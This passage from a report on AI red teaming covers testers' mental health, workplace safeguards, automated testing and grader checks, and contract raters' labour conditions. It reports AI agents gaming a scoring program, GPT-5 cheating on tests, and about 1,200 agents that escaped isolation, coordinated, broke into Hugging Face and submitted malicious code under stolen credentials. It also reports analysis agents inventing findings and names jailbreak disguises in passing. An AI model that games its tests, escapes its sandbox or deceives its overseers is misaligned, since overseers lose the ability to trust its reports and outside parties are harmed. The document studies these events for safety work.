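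In the workshops, however, moral injury was among the three challenges, out of eleven, that participants were least inclined to recognise. They agreed much more strongly that the work caused psychological and physical symptoms, went unappreciated and lacked career opportunities. Almost all of them were moderators, annotators, designers or managers, so this fits the theory that moral injury mainly affects those who create the material. It also fits a simpler theory that moral injury is uncommon in this kind of work.

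Later papers sometimes overstate the evidence. Pendse and colleagues write that red teamers report moral injury, nightmares, impaired sleep and symptoms of PTSD, citing Zhang and colleagues among other sources. But Zhang and colleagues reported most of these symptoms for all content workers together, and only nine of the 67 people surveyed were red teamers. Gillespie and colleagues cite the same study for moral injury. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-authored all three papers, so their agreement shouldn't count as three independent findings.

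*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a more positive experience from an early Anthropic project, in which crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks. The researchers asked trust-and-safety experts how to protect participants, built the advice into the experiments, and measured participants' well-being. They reported that participants generally enjoyed the task and felt motivated by a mission to make AI systems less harmful.

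Several differences between the two groups could explain this:

- **Selection.** Crowdworkers who dislike a task can usually stop, so those who stayed probably liked it more. But Zhang and colleagues say that their own sample may also favour people who have persevered, so selection can't easily explain the whole difference.
- **Dose.** The red teamers in the AURA survey handled such content for a median of 15 hours a week. A crowdworker who joins a research project now and then may do far less.
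- **Content.** Anthropic's participants were attacking language models, which answered in text. Six of the nine red teamers in the AURA survey also worked with images, and one interviewee had to generate sexual content, child endangerment, violence and racism.
- **Choice.** The instruction to make a chatbot behave badly leaves a lot of freedom in how to do it. Employees may have to test whatever is on the schedule.

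The answers could also depend on who asks. Anthropic was asking people it was paying, while Zhang and colleagues ran an anonymous survey that asked explicitly about harms and challenges. The findings may not conflict, since a tester can enjoy hunting for a weakness in the afternoon and feel bad that night about what she wrote. An employer could learn more by asking the same few questions at the end of a session, a week later and a few months later, and by comparing people who chose their topics with people who didn't.

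### Evidence from content moderators

Content moderators are the closest large group for comparison, and they probably have a harder time on average. They may have to look at thousands of graphic images or videos a day, many of which show real victims, while the people in a model's output usually don't exist. Red teaming can still be disturbing, though. Selinger and Leong wrote that they would remember one image of a dead face for far too long.

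Content moderators can become seriously ill. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of PTSD that clinicians at a Barcelona hospital connected with the work. Gillespie and colleagues note that the diagnostic criteria for PTSD include repeated exposure to traumatic material at work. Moderators have relied on this criterion in lawsuits against their employers. Surveys are needed to find out how common such harm is, since a single case shows only that it is possible.

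The most alarming figure comes from Pendse and colleagues, who say that 93.1% of the 188 moderators surveyed by Spence and colleagues had moderate to severe persistent distress. The percentage is possible, since it corresponds to 175 people, but Pendse and colleagues write "only 93.1%", which makes no sense for such a high number and suggests an editing mistake. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the rare nightmares and fair-to-good sleep in the AURA survey, although the two surveys measured different things. Anyone estimating the risk to red teamers should check the figure against Spence and colleagues' own results before using it.

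The link between exposure and distress is more useful to an employer. Pendse and colleagues report that moderators in the same survey who saw distressing content more often were more distressed. Zhang and colleagues found that people slept worse if they spent more hours a week on such content (a correlation of 0.36) or more hours a day without a break (0.43). Squaring these correlations shows that each measure accounts for only about 13% and 18%, respectively, of the differences in sleep. People with longer hours may also have had worse jobs in other ways. Still, both surveys found that people with more exposure fared worse, and an employer can change how many hours people spend on this content.

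Employers also have a safety reason to protect red teamers' health. One content worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful material can cloud a person's judgment. Pendse and colleagues write that persistent, uncontrollable stress can reduce creativity, which red teamers need to invent new attacks. They present this as a question for research, since nobody has shown that better care leads to better red teaming.

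### The strain of believing the stakes are extreme

An evaluator may spend her day running harmless-looking tests of whether a model can copy itself or help with a biological weapon. If she believes that AI could kill everyone, taking an evening off can feel irresponsible. This strain has a different cause from the distress a red teamer can feel after playing a criminal or looking at disturbing pictures, and one person can have both.

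In 2026, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published an interview with Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org. His team had surveyed people working on existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression, but the typical respondent ticked six psychological challenges on a list.

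| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Challenges at least moderately reduce their effectiveness | 52% |
| Have considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

We can't tell from these numbers how common such problems are among AI evaluators. The sample is small and covers several causes, people who were struggling may have been more likely to answer, and a ready-made list makes it easy to tick many items. There was also no comparison group of people in other demanding jobs.

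As a rough comparison, 51% of about 7,600 postdocs in a 2020 *Nature* survey had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. The two questions aren't identical, but the similar results are a reason to hesitate before blaming fear of catastrophe. Long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers could produce much the same answers, regardless of how important the work is.

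Academics suffer from low pay and a shortage of permanent posts. AI safety is comparatively well funded, but many people enter it through fellowships that last only a few months and then have to apply for something else, and good pay doesn't remove that insecurity. Similar distress in AI safety therefore need not have an additional cause, though the stakes may contribute. To find out how much they do, researchers would have to compare people with similar contracts and hours who differ in how dangerous they believe AI to be.

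An employer can act before anyone settles this question, because the first remedies are the same whatever the answer. It can decide in advance when a test is finished, name one person to be on call at the weekend so that the others can stop working, and avoid praising people for working through the night. It can also explain who decides on a release and what other checks exist, so that an evaluator doesn't think of herself as the last line of defence. These suggestions are based on the pattern of complaints, not on trials. Greenberg argues that constant effort isn't the best way to achieve more, and points out that Olympic athletes plan their rest.

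Ordinary therapy may need adjusting. Greenberg describes a common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a patient weighs the evidence for and against a frightening thought. This can help someone who fears that an unanswered message means a friend dislikes her, but it helps less when a patient has studied the evidence on AI for years and still thinks the danger is real. Her therapist may do better to help her live with the worry than to examine whether it is justified.

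### Safeguards through the working day

Employers can borrow safeguards from moderators, actors and journalists, but none of the evidence for these measures comes from a trial with red teamers.

| Safeguard | Best support | Whom it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent and refusal | Requests in interviews and workshops | Mostly moderators and labellers |
| Limits on exposure | Surveys that link more exposure to worse sleep or distress | Moderators and other content workers |
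| Blurred or greyscale images | An experiment on blurring, and users' ratings | Crowdworkers and other content workers |
| De-roling | Professional practice | Actors |
| Debriefing among peers | A survey that links talking to colleagues with less distress | Moderators |
| Care after the contract | No direct test | Inferred from symptoms that persist |

Employers can start protecting red teamers before their first session. Some workers Zhang and colleagues interviewed had expected an easy job, and one workshop participant said their own team was recruiting with an "absurdly vague" description. Zhang and colleagues recommend listing the types of content in the job advertisement and showing new staff AI-generated examples. An employer could then ask new staff whether they are willing to work with each type, since someone joining a team that tests an image generator might accept gore and racist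 caricatures but refuse sexual violence.

Refusal has to be free of penalty, or consent means little. The employer should have other work ready at the same pay, let people change their answers without giving reasons, and ask someone other than the line manager to keep the list. It also shouldn't assume that a Black tester wants to spend the week on racist output because she will recognise more of it. One red teamer in the AURA study wanted diverse teams for exactly that skill, but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect. (The section on authority returns to who gets the distressing tasks.)

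The main safeguard during a session is a time limit, though nobody knows how much exposure is safe. Red teamers in the AURA survey typically worked with disturbing content for 90 minutes at a stretch. This isn't a tested limit, but teams could start with one 90-minute block, followed by writing the report or retesting an old fault, with no second block on days with the worst material. Targets for hours or volume undermine such limits, and several content workers said these targets made them feel they had to keep going.

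People also differ in how much distressing material they can handle. Some journalists who work with images of war compare the images to radiation, which is dangerous above a certain dose, and learn to notice when they have had too much. The psychologist Cait McMahon suggests that each person write down how stress affects their behaviour, emotions, sense of purpose and body. One person drinks more and misses deadlines, while another feels sick or begins to doubt that the work matters. A red teamer could write such a list before she starts and reread it every Friday. The list is for her own use, since giving it to a manager would make it a form of surveillance.

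A prepared list of prompts can spare a red teamer from having to invent cruel ones. A fixed list won't turn up new kinds of failure, so it makes sense to use one only for the categories she finds hardest. Varied assignments may also help. Research on social workers led Bell and colleagues to recommend mixed caseloads, and Pendse and colleagues suggest the same for red teams. Software can also run some of the most distressing tests, as the next section discusses.

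Blurring, greyscale, smaller pictures, blocked faces and muted sound can make disturbing material less shocking. In 2020, Das, Dang and Lease tested blurring that workers can adjust and concluded that it helps moderators reduce their exposure while remaining fast and accurate. Content workers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues rated controls for video and audio speed most useful, at 4.1 out of 5. The longer people worked without a break, the more useful they found blurring and blocked faces.

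It seems sensible to turn on image filters, such as blurring and black and white, by default and let each person turn them off. One interviewee needed black and white, while another viewed images unfiltered because they had to understand the context. Filters help red teamers less than they help moderators, because a red teamer can't blur text that she has to write. Someone judging whether a generated wound looks realistic also needs to see at least part of the image clearly.

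At the end of the session, she can put the character away. De-roling is a deliberate routine for leaving a played character behind, and actors use it to remind themselves who they are apart from the role. For a red teamer, Pendse and colleagues suggest a separate computer profile or username for the attacker, and a separate chat application for the work. They also adapt an exercise in which actors think of the character as another person whom they know. A simple version might take ten minutes:

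1. She saves her notes and logs out of the attacker's profile.
2. She writes down one thing that the attacker wanted and one thing that she wants herself.
3. She leaves the room, or at least the desk, and does something unrelated before she opens her own messages.

The routine takes little effort and is unlikely to do harm, but the only reason to expect it to work is actors' experience. One red teamer in the AURA study was satisfied with a walk or a game of Tetris after the occasional disturbing image, and that may be enough for people who do this work only occasionally. Employers should offer such routines without insisting on a particular one, since someone who finds an exercise silly will probably get little from it.

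The performing arts scholar Kate Busselle distinguishes debriefing, which is reflecting on how it felt to play a role, from de-roling, which is returning to oneself. A red team could debrief once a week by talking about how it felt to succeed with an ugly attack, as well as how the attack worked. A tester may then discover that her colleagues also felt both proud and disgusted. People who don't want to talk should be able to stay away or keep a journal instead.

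Peer support has somewhat better evidence than the other measures, though this evidence doesn't come from red teamers either. Pendse and colleagues report that, in a study by Spence and colleagues, moderators who talked to coworkers had lower distress. So did those whose employer made mental health services available, but using the services wasn't significantly associated with less distress. People in the worst state are the most likely to seek therapy, which could hide any benefit. Peer support may also not be what lowers distress, since people who feel well may find it easier to talk to coworkers.

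Professional help also goes unused for other reasons. All 67 people in the AURA survey had access to it, but only 48 used it, including five of the nine red teamers. One interviewee felt the sessions were a waste because they weren't allowed to talk about problems outside work. Moderators in other studies feared that a counsellor would report them to their employer, or that their stories would traumatise the counsellor. Gillespie and colleagues therefore criticise organisers of red-teaming events who concluded that an event was safe because nobody had visited the therapists on call.

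A red teamer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may not know whether she can tell a doctor why she can't sleep. Pendse and colleagues think these agreements may cover only the weaknesses that testers discover, not their feelings, and they hope red teamers from different companies could meet to support one another. Employers should tell staff what they can share. The contract can explicitly allow them to describe the kind of material they worked with, and how it affected them, to clinicians, close family and a peer group, as long as they leave out the model's name and the method of attack. The counsellor should work for an independent provider that tells the employer nothing about individuals.

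Symptoms can persist long after exposure, so care that stops when the contract ends will miss some of the people who need it. This matters most for outside experts and contract raters, who may work for only a few weeks and often have no health cover through the job. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that well-being sessions weren't for vendors. The company that commissions the work could pay for a fixed number of counselling sessions that people can use within, say, a year of their last assignment. No study described here tests how long the offer should last, but long follow-up is feasible for moderators. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked people in a tailored support programme over 18 months.

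Employers may prefer not to measure health, because bad results could expose them to legal claims. An anonymous survey run by an outside group would reduce the risk to individual workers. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* offers a model. It covers 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company, an 80% response rate that makes the results less likely to over-represent distressed or contented workers. Its questionnaire covers symptoms, use of the well-being service, worries about confidentiality, and whether workers think the professional understands the pressures of the job. A red team of six is too small for its own anonymous survey, since a manager could guess who gave which answer. Small teams would have to pool their answers with those of other companies.

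## Dividing the work between people and automated testers

Letting software run the most distressing tests protects people's health, and automation can also save time and money. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues published the first well-known example of automated red teaming. One language model wrote questions meant to provoke a chatbot, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) picked out the offensive replies. By late 2026, automated systems can help with every step of a test campaign, but they do some steps much better than others.

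### The steps of a campaign

Suppose that a pharmacy wants to test a new version of its chatbot before customers use it.

| Step | What automated systems can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to worry about | List failures from earlier versions and published tests | Decide which harms matter most for these customers |
| Write attacks | Produce hundreds of variations on a known attack, and some new ones | Add local knowledge and look for kinds of failure that nobody has listed |
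| Run the attacks | Hold the conversations, repeat them and keep the logs | Set limits on what the automated tester may do |
| Grade the answers | Apply a fixed rule, or have a language model judge free text | Write the standard and settle disputed cases |
| Check the grader | Show where two graders disagree | Judge a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts |
| Interpret the results | Group similar failures and draft a summary | Judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
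| Decide | Assemble the evidence | Release, repair or delay the chatbot, and answer for the decision |

People who design a red-teaming exercise start with a threat model, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains in *AI Red-Teaming Design*. The model describes the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise. The pharmacy's threat model might include a tired parent who asks about a child's dose at night and gives the child's weight in the wrong unit. In *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, CSET points out that an automation framework can't tell testers which kinds of failure to look for. It's worth asking a language model for suggestions, but someone who knows the customers has to decide which failures matter most, for example that a wrong dose is worse than a rude joke.

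Software is good at writing and running attacks once somebody has described the target. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used Petri, a tool that stages adversarial situations to draw out bad behaviour and can keep a conversation going for several turns. It also used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. These disguised a harmful request by adding text to the end, giving the model a role to play, or rewording the request. Software can combine such disguises with thousands of requests overnight. But CSET warns that a tool that only sends prompts misses attackers who bypass the safeguards entirely.

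How much of the grading software can do depends on what counts as a failure. A fixed rule can check whether the chatbot gave the right number of milligrams. A language model can judge whether a warning was clear, and can also read long records of a model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating on its tests.

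### Checking the grader

An automated grader makes mistakes, so somebody has to find out how many. Suppose the pharmacy's grader reads 10,000 test conversations, marks 300 as failures and passes the other 9,700. A pharmacist then reads 100 of the marked conversations and 300 of the passed ones. Software picks them at random and hides the grader's verdicts. She finds 80 failures among the 100 and 3 among the 300.

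Real failures that the grader marked = 300 × 80/100 = 240

Failures that the grader passed = 9,700 × 3/300 = 97

Share of failures caught = 240 / (240 + 97) = 0.71

If she had read only the marked conversations, she would know that the grader is right four times out of five when it reports a failure, but not that it probably misses more than a quarter of all failures. That second estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three cases. The 95% interval for the share of failures among the passed conversations runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, or between about 20 and 280 missed failures. Even if the figure of 240 is exactly right, the grader could be catching anywhere from 46% to 92% of failures. To narrow this range, she has to read more of the passed conversations, even though almost none of them contain a failure.

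A second automated grader is cheaper than a pharmacist, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about AI safety research. They argue that much of this research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so the results can look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A team could then wrongly believe it has made a system safe, even if none of the AI agents was trying to sabotage the work.

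### Two studies of automated researchers

The best recent evidence on what AI agents can take over comes from their use in research, which shares several steps with a test campaign. Chen and colleagues studied whether agents could repair ten known failures in a model's behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, devised a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It could then look at the other agents' results and try again.

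The scoring program first measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved on each of three to five tests:

Share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The program then took the geometric mean of these shares, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.29, while their ordinary average is 0.37. If the model doesn't improve at all on one test, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't win by doing very well on a single test.

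The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

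Chen and colleagues, who worked mostly at Anthropic, don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually a little too high. Chen and colleagues take the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

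They also had to catch agents that cheated, and they found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, which could have scored higher by chance. In others, the agent copied the format of the tests into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught, and Claude Opus 4.8 also did the final review of the suspicious cases.

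Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a less well-defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent based on the same Claude model had six days and $3,000 worth of model use to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

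The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents failed at judgment, giving up sensible initial hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

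AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the flaws that the human experts later named, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how well the AI reviewers distinguish good research from bad, because both papers were bad.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. But a run with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models, which may do better.

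These findings conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score to improve and a quick way to measure it, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what would answer the question and when the evidence was good enough. A red teamer's job can include both kinds of task. "Find as many prompts as you can that make the chatbot give a wrong dose" resembles Chen and colleagues' task, and an agent will probably do it well. "Find out whether this chatbot is safe for parents of small children" is closer to Kirgis and colleagues' task, and an agent may return a long, careful-looking report based on the wrong tests.

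### Investigating 70,000 messages in six days

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They describe their methods in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

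The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 583 hours to read them, or almost 15 working weeks. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours, and reading them all would take more than 30 years of full-time work.

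They therefore had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents often managed trees of further agents and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators asked the questions, inspected selected passages and checked what they could. METR estimates that they used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided for free.

Checking was hard because both the messages and the analyses were difficult to understand. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one of those agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators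 asked for a second review, and another agent replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

A second automated opinion thus made the error worse, perhaps because both came from the same model. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that their analysis agents had lied, but aren't confident they would have noticed.

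They got more from a small random sample. To find out whether their transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. An investigator who knows what she wants to learn can check 100 messages thoroughly, even when she can't read all 70,000.

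METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that nobody could have done the investigation in the available time without the agents. Both claims are probably right. An employer with this much material should budget for people's checking time as well as for the software, since six days of checking was too little for a thousand pages.

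### When automation improves the job

The management scholar Sarah Bankins and the philosopher Paul Formosa distinguish three paths for AI in a workplace. It can replace some of a person's tasks, leave her "tending the machine", or amplify her skills. The same software could lead a red team down any of these paths.

If software takes over retesting old faults, a red teamer who spends the saved time on new attacks has a better job than before. If her manager instead gives her twice as many products to cover, she has the same job at a faster pace. If retesting was all she did, her employer has to consider whether the job is still needed.

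A red teamer who looks after an automated tester restarts stalled runs, deletes duplicates and labels the answers that the grader couldn't classify. This work is necessary, but she chooses none of it and rarely sees what it leads to. METR's investigators also spent much of their time looking after automated analysts, but their version of the task was better because they had decided what to ask and had to judge the answers.

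Software can amplify a tester's skill. Suppose she suspects that the pharmacy's chatbot misreads doses when customers switch between Polish and English. By hand, she could try perhaps ten conversations in a morning. With an automated tester, she can describe her suspicion in the afternoon and have the results of 500 variations the next day. The idea is still hers, and she learns much sooner whether she was right.

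Zhang, Suh and colleagues argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* for automation that supports the people who do this work. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, who organised a 2026 workshop, similarly wanted to expand red teaming while keeping human expertise and well-being central. In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (2026), they suggest libraries of scenarios, role prompts for red teamers, and ways of calibrating automated tests. For example, a red teamer could start from a colleague's scenario and change the parts that don't fit her product.

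A company may be tempted instead to automate the writing of attacks first, because software does it quickly, and keep people to grade the difficult answers that still need human judgment. The red teamer then has much the same job as a content moderator, since she still sees the disturbing answers but no longer has the interesting work of devising attacks. Her employer also loses expertise, because someone who stops devising attacks will gradually know less about why they work and may not recognise a new one in the logs.

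One good objection to keeping the creative part for people is that software may be more inventive than people expect. When Chen and colleagues started 30 groups of agents with human ideas, they did about as well as 30 groups that chose their own direction. Left alone, the agents tended to repeat themselves, and 98% of their methods against sycophancy used the same basic approach. But when Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel, the winning method scored 64 for novelty, compared with 36 for the human ideas. A language model's rating is a doubtful measure of originality, and on the Petri tests the more novel method did better against one failure and worse against another. Still, an employer can't assume that people will always have the more original ideas. The case for human invention is stronger where no test exists yet, since these agents needed a score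 to work towards.

The other objection comes from red teamers. One of those quoted earlier preferred a prepared list of prompts because she found it comforting not to have invented them. For her, automating the writing of racist or violent prompts would remove the worst part of the job, even though it is also the creative part. An employer can ask each red teamer which categories she wants to keep. She may, for example, want to keep inventing ways to extract hidden instructions but stop writing threats.

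### Which tasks people want to keep

Research on other occupations suggests that this choice matters to people. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer-based tasks from their own occupations. They compared the ratings with a patent-based index of how strongly AI affects each task. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed tasks with personal contact, relationships and awareness of other people's emotions.

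Exposure in this study means AI could plausibly do a task or speed it up considerably. It doesn't mean that an employer has automated the task or that the worker enjoys it less afterwards. A patent also shows only what an inventor hoped to do. Ranjit and colleagues therefore conclude only that AI may affect enjoyable tasks disproportionately.

The more pointless workers find a task, the more they want to hand it to AI, according to *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026), which appears to use the same group of workers. The researchers measured pointlessness with five statements based on Graeber's theory of bullshit jobs, such as that nothing important would change if the worker stopped doing the task. When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher, workers' wish to hand it to AI was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale.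 Workers also thought such tasks needed less human involvement. Routine procedures, such as processing loan applications, tended to score high on pointlessness, while tasks that required decisions or coordination with other people tended to score low.

If testers feel the same way, they will want to give up logging, formatting and repeated runs, but keep choosing targets and discussing strange cases. Their feelings are a poor guide, though, to how closely somebody should watch the automated version. The evaluator described earlier was sick of a test whose results the release committee read first. Software could run that test, but someone would still have to make sure it worked. Ghia and colleagues likewise warn that tasks that feel pointless may serve important functions such as accountability, and that workers' opinions don't show whether AI can do those tasks.

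The workers who oversee AI agents every day are mostly programmers. Faas and colleagues cite interviews that Dhanorkar and colleagues conducted with developers who supervise software agents, and summarize them as pointing mainly to losses in mastery and autonomy. They also cite the interviews among studies in which automation condensed and intensified people's work. The same effect seems plausible for testers, because automation first takes over the easy cases that used to give them a rest.

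Anthropic surveyed and interviewed its engineers and researchers in 2025. Many said they got more done with Claude, but some worried about losing the technical skills they needed to check its work. The worries are perhaps more credible than the reported gains, because Anthropic sells Claude and benefits from good news about it. AI company staff are also unusually keen on the technology and may cope with it better than contract raters would.

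Employers can also use AI to monitor the testers, for example with software that tracks how fast raters work. In Nikolova's Dutch experiment, mentioned earlier, participants read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker whose factory introduces a safety system that checks for faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of tiredness. Depending on the group, trained people, AI or both did the monitoring. Participants judged the worker's job before and after reading about the change.

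Nikolova had expected adding human supervisors to soften the drop in ratings that AI alone caused, but it hardly did. The combined system lowered ratings of meaningfulness as much as AI alone. Participants thought AI protected workers as effectively as people did, but with less respect for their privacy and dignity.

The effects are small and concern the people being monitored, not their supervisors. Still, they are a reason for employers to doubt that raters will mind automated monitoring less if a manager also looks at the results.

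### How newcomers learn to test

A junior tester usually begins with the tasks that are easiest to automate. She repeats known attacks, grades simple answers and writes up the logs. This work isn't very interesting, but she sees hundreds of ordinary answers and learns what an odd one looks like. Later she can judge whether a result matters, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly. If software does all the junior tasks, the employer saves money for a few years and then has trouble replacing its senior testers.

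This argument rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Nobody has followed junior AI testers for long enough to see which tasks taught them their judgment, and some traditional junior work probably teaches very little. A newcomer may learn more from ten difficult, well-explained cases than from a thousand easy ones. Automated tools could even help her, since she can use an afternoon to try out an idea that would once have taken a week. But she may also ask the software questions she would once have asked a colleague. She gets an answer, but the colleague doesn't find out what she doesn't understand. Some of Anthropic's staff reported that junior colleagues came to them with fewer questions.

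Helping to check the grader would give newcomers the unaided practice recommended earlier. A junior tester could judge 50 conversations a week without seeing the grader's verdicts. A senior colleague would then go through the cases where she and the grader disagree, along with a few where they agree, since both can be wrong. The junior tester would learn from her colleague's explanations, and the employer could use the results to estimate how often the grader fails. The employer shouldn't count her judgments in that estimate until she agrees with her senior colleagues about as often as they agree with one another.

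She should also plan and run one small campaign by herself in her first few months, from the threat model to the recommendation. She can use automated tools for any step, as long as she has to explain why she chose these tests and what they don't cover. (Some experienced testers have the opposite problem, because their judgments serve to train the system that may replace them. The next section discusses what they should get for it.)

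### What to automate first

An employer can start by automating tasks that the testers would be glad to lose and whose results are quick to check. Tasks in which a mistake could go unnoticed until it had affected the decision should come last. Automating whatever software does fastest would instead put writing attacks and drafting conclusions near the top of the list.

For the pharmacy, the order might look like this:

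1. Software repeats old tests on the new version, keeps the logs and removes duplicates. A tester can check this in minutes by repeating a few of the tests by hand.
2. It writes variations on attacks that a red teamer has devised, and takes over the categories that she finds most distressing. She decides which other attacks she wants to write herself.
3. It grades the answers, once the pharmacist has measured how many failures it misses. If she changes the standard or the supplier changes the grading model, she has to measure this again.
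4. It suggests new threats and drafts the interpretation, but only after the testers have written down their own, so that they don't simply adopt the software's view.

The decision to release the chatbot stays with people who can be held accountable for it. They also need enough time to disagree with the summary they are given.

Testers' distress can justify an exception to the rule about checking. If the images in a test are horrifying, automating the grading may be right even though checking it properly is expensive. The employer then has to accept a less certain result or find a few volunteers to check a small sample under the safeguards described in the previous section.

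The list will go out of date, perhaps within months. An employer can update it by trying Kirgis and colleagues' method on a small scale. After a red teamer finishes a campaign, the employer gives an automated tester the same threat model and deadline, but not her report. She then reviews its results as strictly as she would a colleague's. Because she knows that a machine produced them and may prefer her own approach, a second person who took no part in the campaign should also review both reports without knowing which is which. If the automated tester finds the failures that matter and reports them as important several times in a row, the employer can hand over that step. If it finds them but lists them among minor results, the red teamer still has to do the interpreting.

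## Pay, hours and contracts for raters and testers

Although software has taken over some testing, AI companies still buy large numbers of human judgments, mostly from people they don't employ. A contract rater may do some of the same work as an in-house red team, but a vendor decides her pay, how long she gets for each task and whether she has work next week.

### From the AI company to the worker

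Many vendors recruit and pay raters for AI companies. SOMO, a Dutch research centre that investigates multinational companies, found almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI, according to Arends (2026) in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for such work.

Recruitment can pass through several companies. In an example from WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, an American company leaves recruitment to a Chinese platform, which passes it on to a Japanese one. Businesses can also find workers through the company that provides their computing power. Amazon's cloud service recommends vendors to its customers but, according to SOMO, doesn't appear to check how those vendors treat their staff.

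Vendors hire people in two main ways. An outsourcing firm such as Sama, based in San Francisco with offices in Nairobi, hires employees who come in for shifts, receive a monthly salary and have some legal protection if the firm lays them off. A platform such as Outlier, owned by Scale AI, hires independent contractors who work from home and earn money by the task or by the hour. In the United States these contractors have no right to overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits, so it costs a platform almost nothing to keep thousands of them waiting for work.

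One company may employ a worker while another controls her working day. A Sama employee whom Arends calls Grace worked on Meta's products with Meta's software, and a Meta system tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers' Association, told Arends that she would expect good pay and protection if she worked for Meta directly.

Vendors rarely promise steady work because they can't count on it themselves. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge, and people in the industry described the usual cycle to him. An AI company notices that its model is weak in chemistry and orders data from a vendor. The vendor finds chemists, who work until they have filled a batch. The job then stops while the AI company checks whether the batch helped. The company may then change the instructions, ask for biologists instead or go to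 another vendor.

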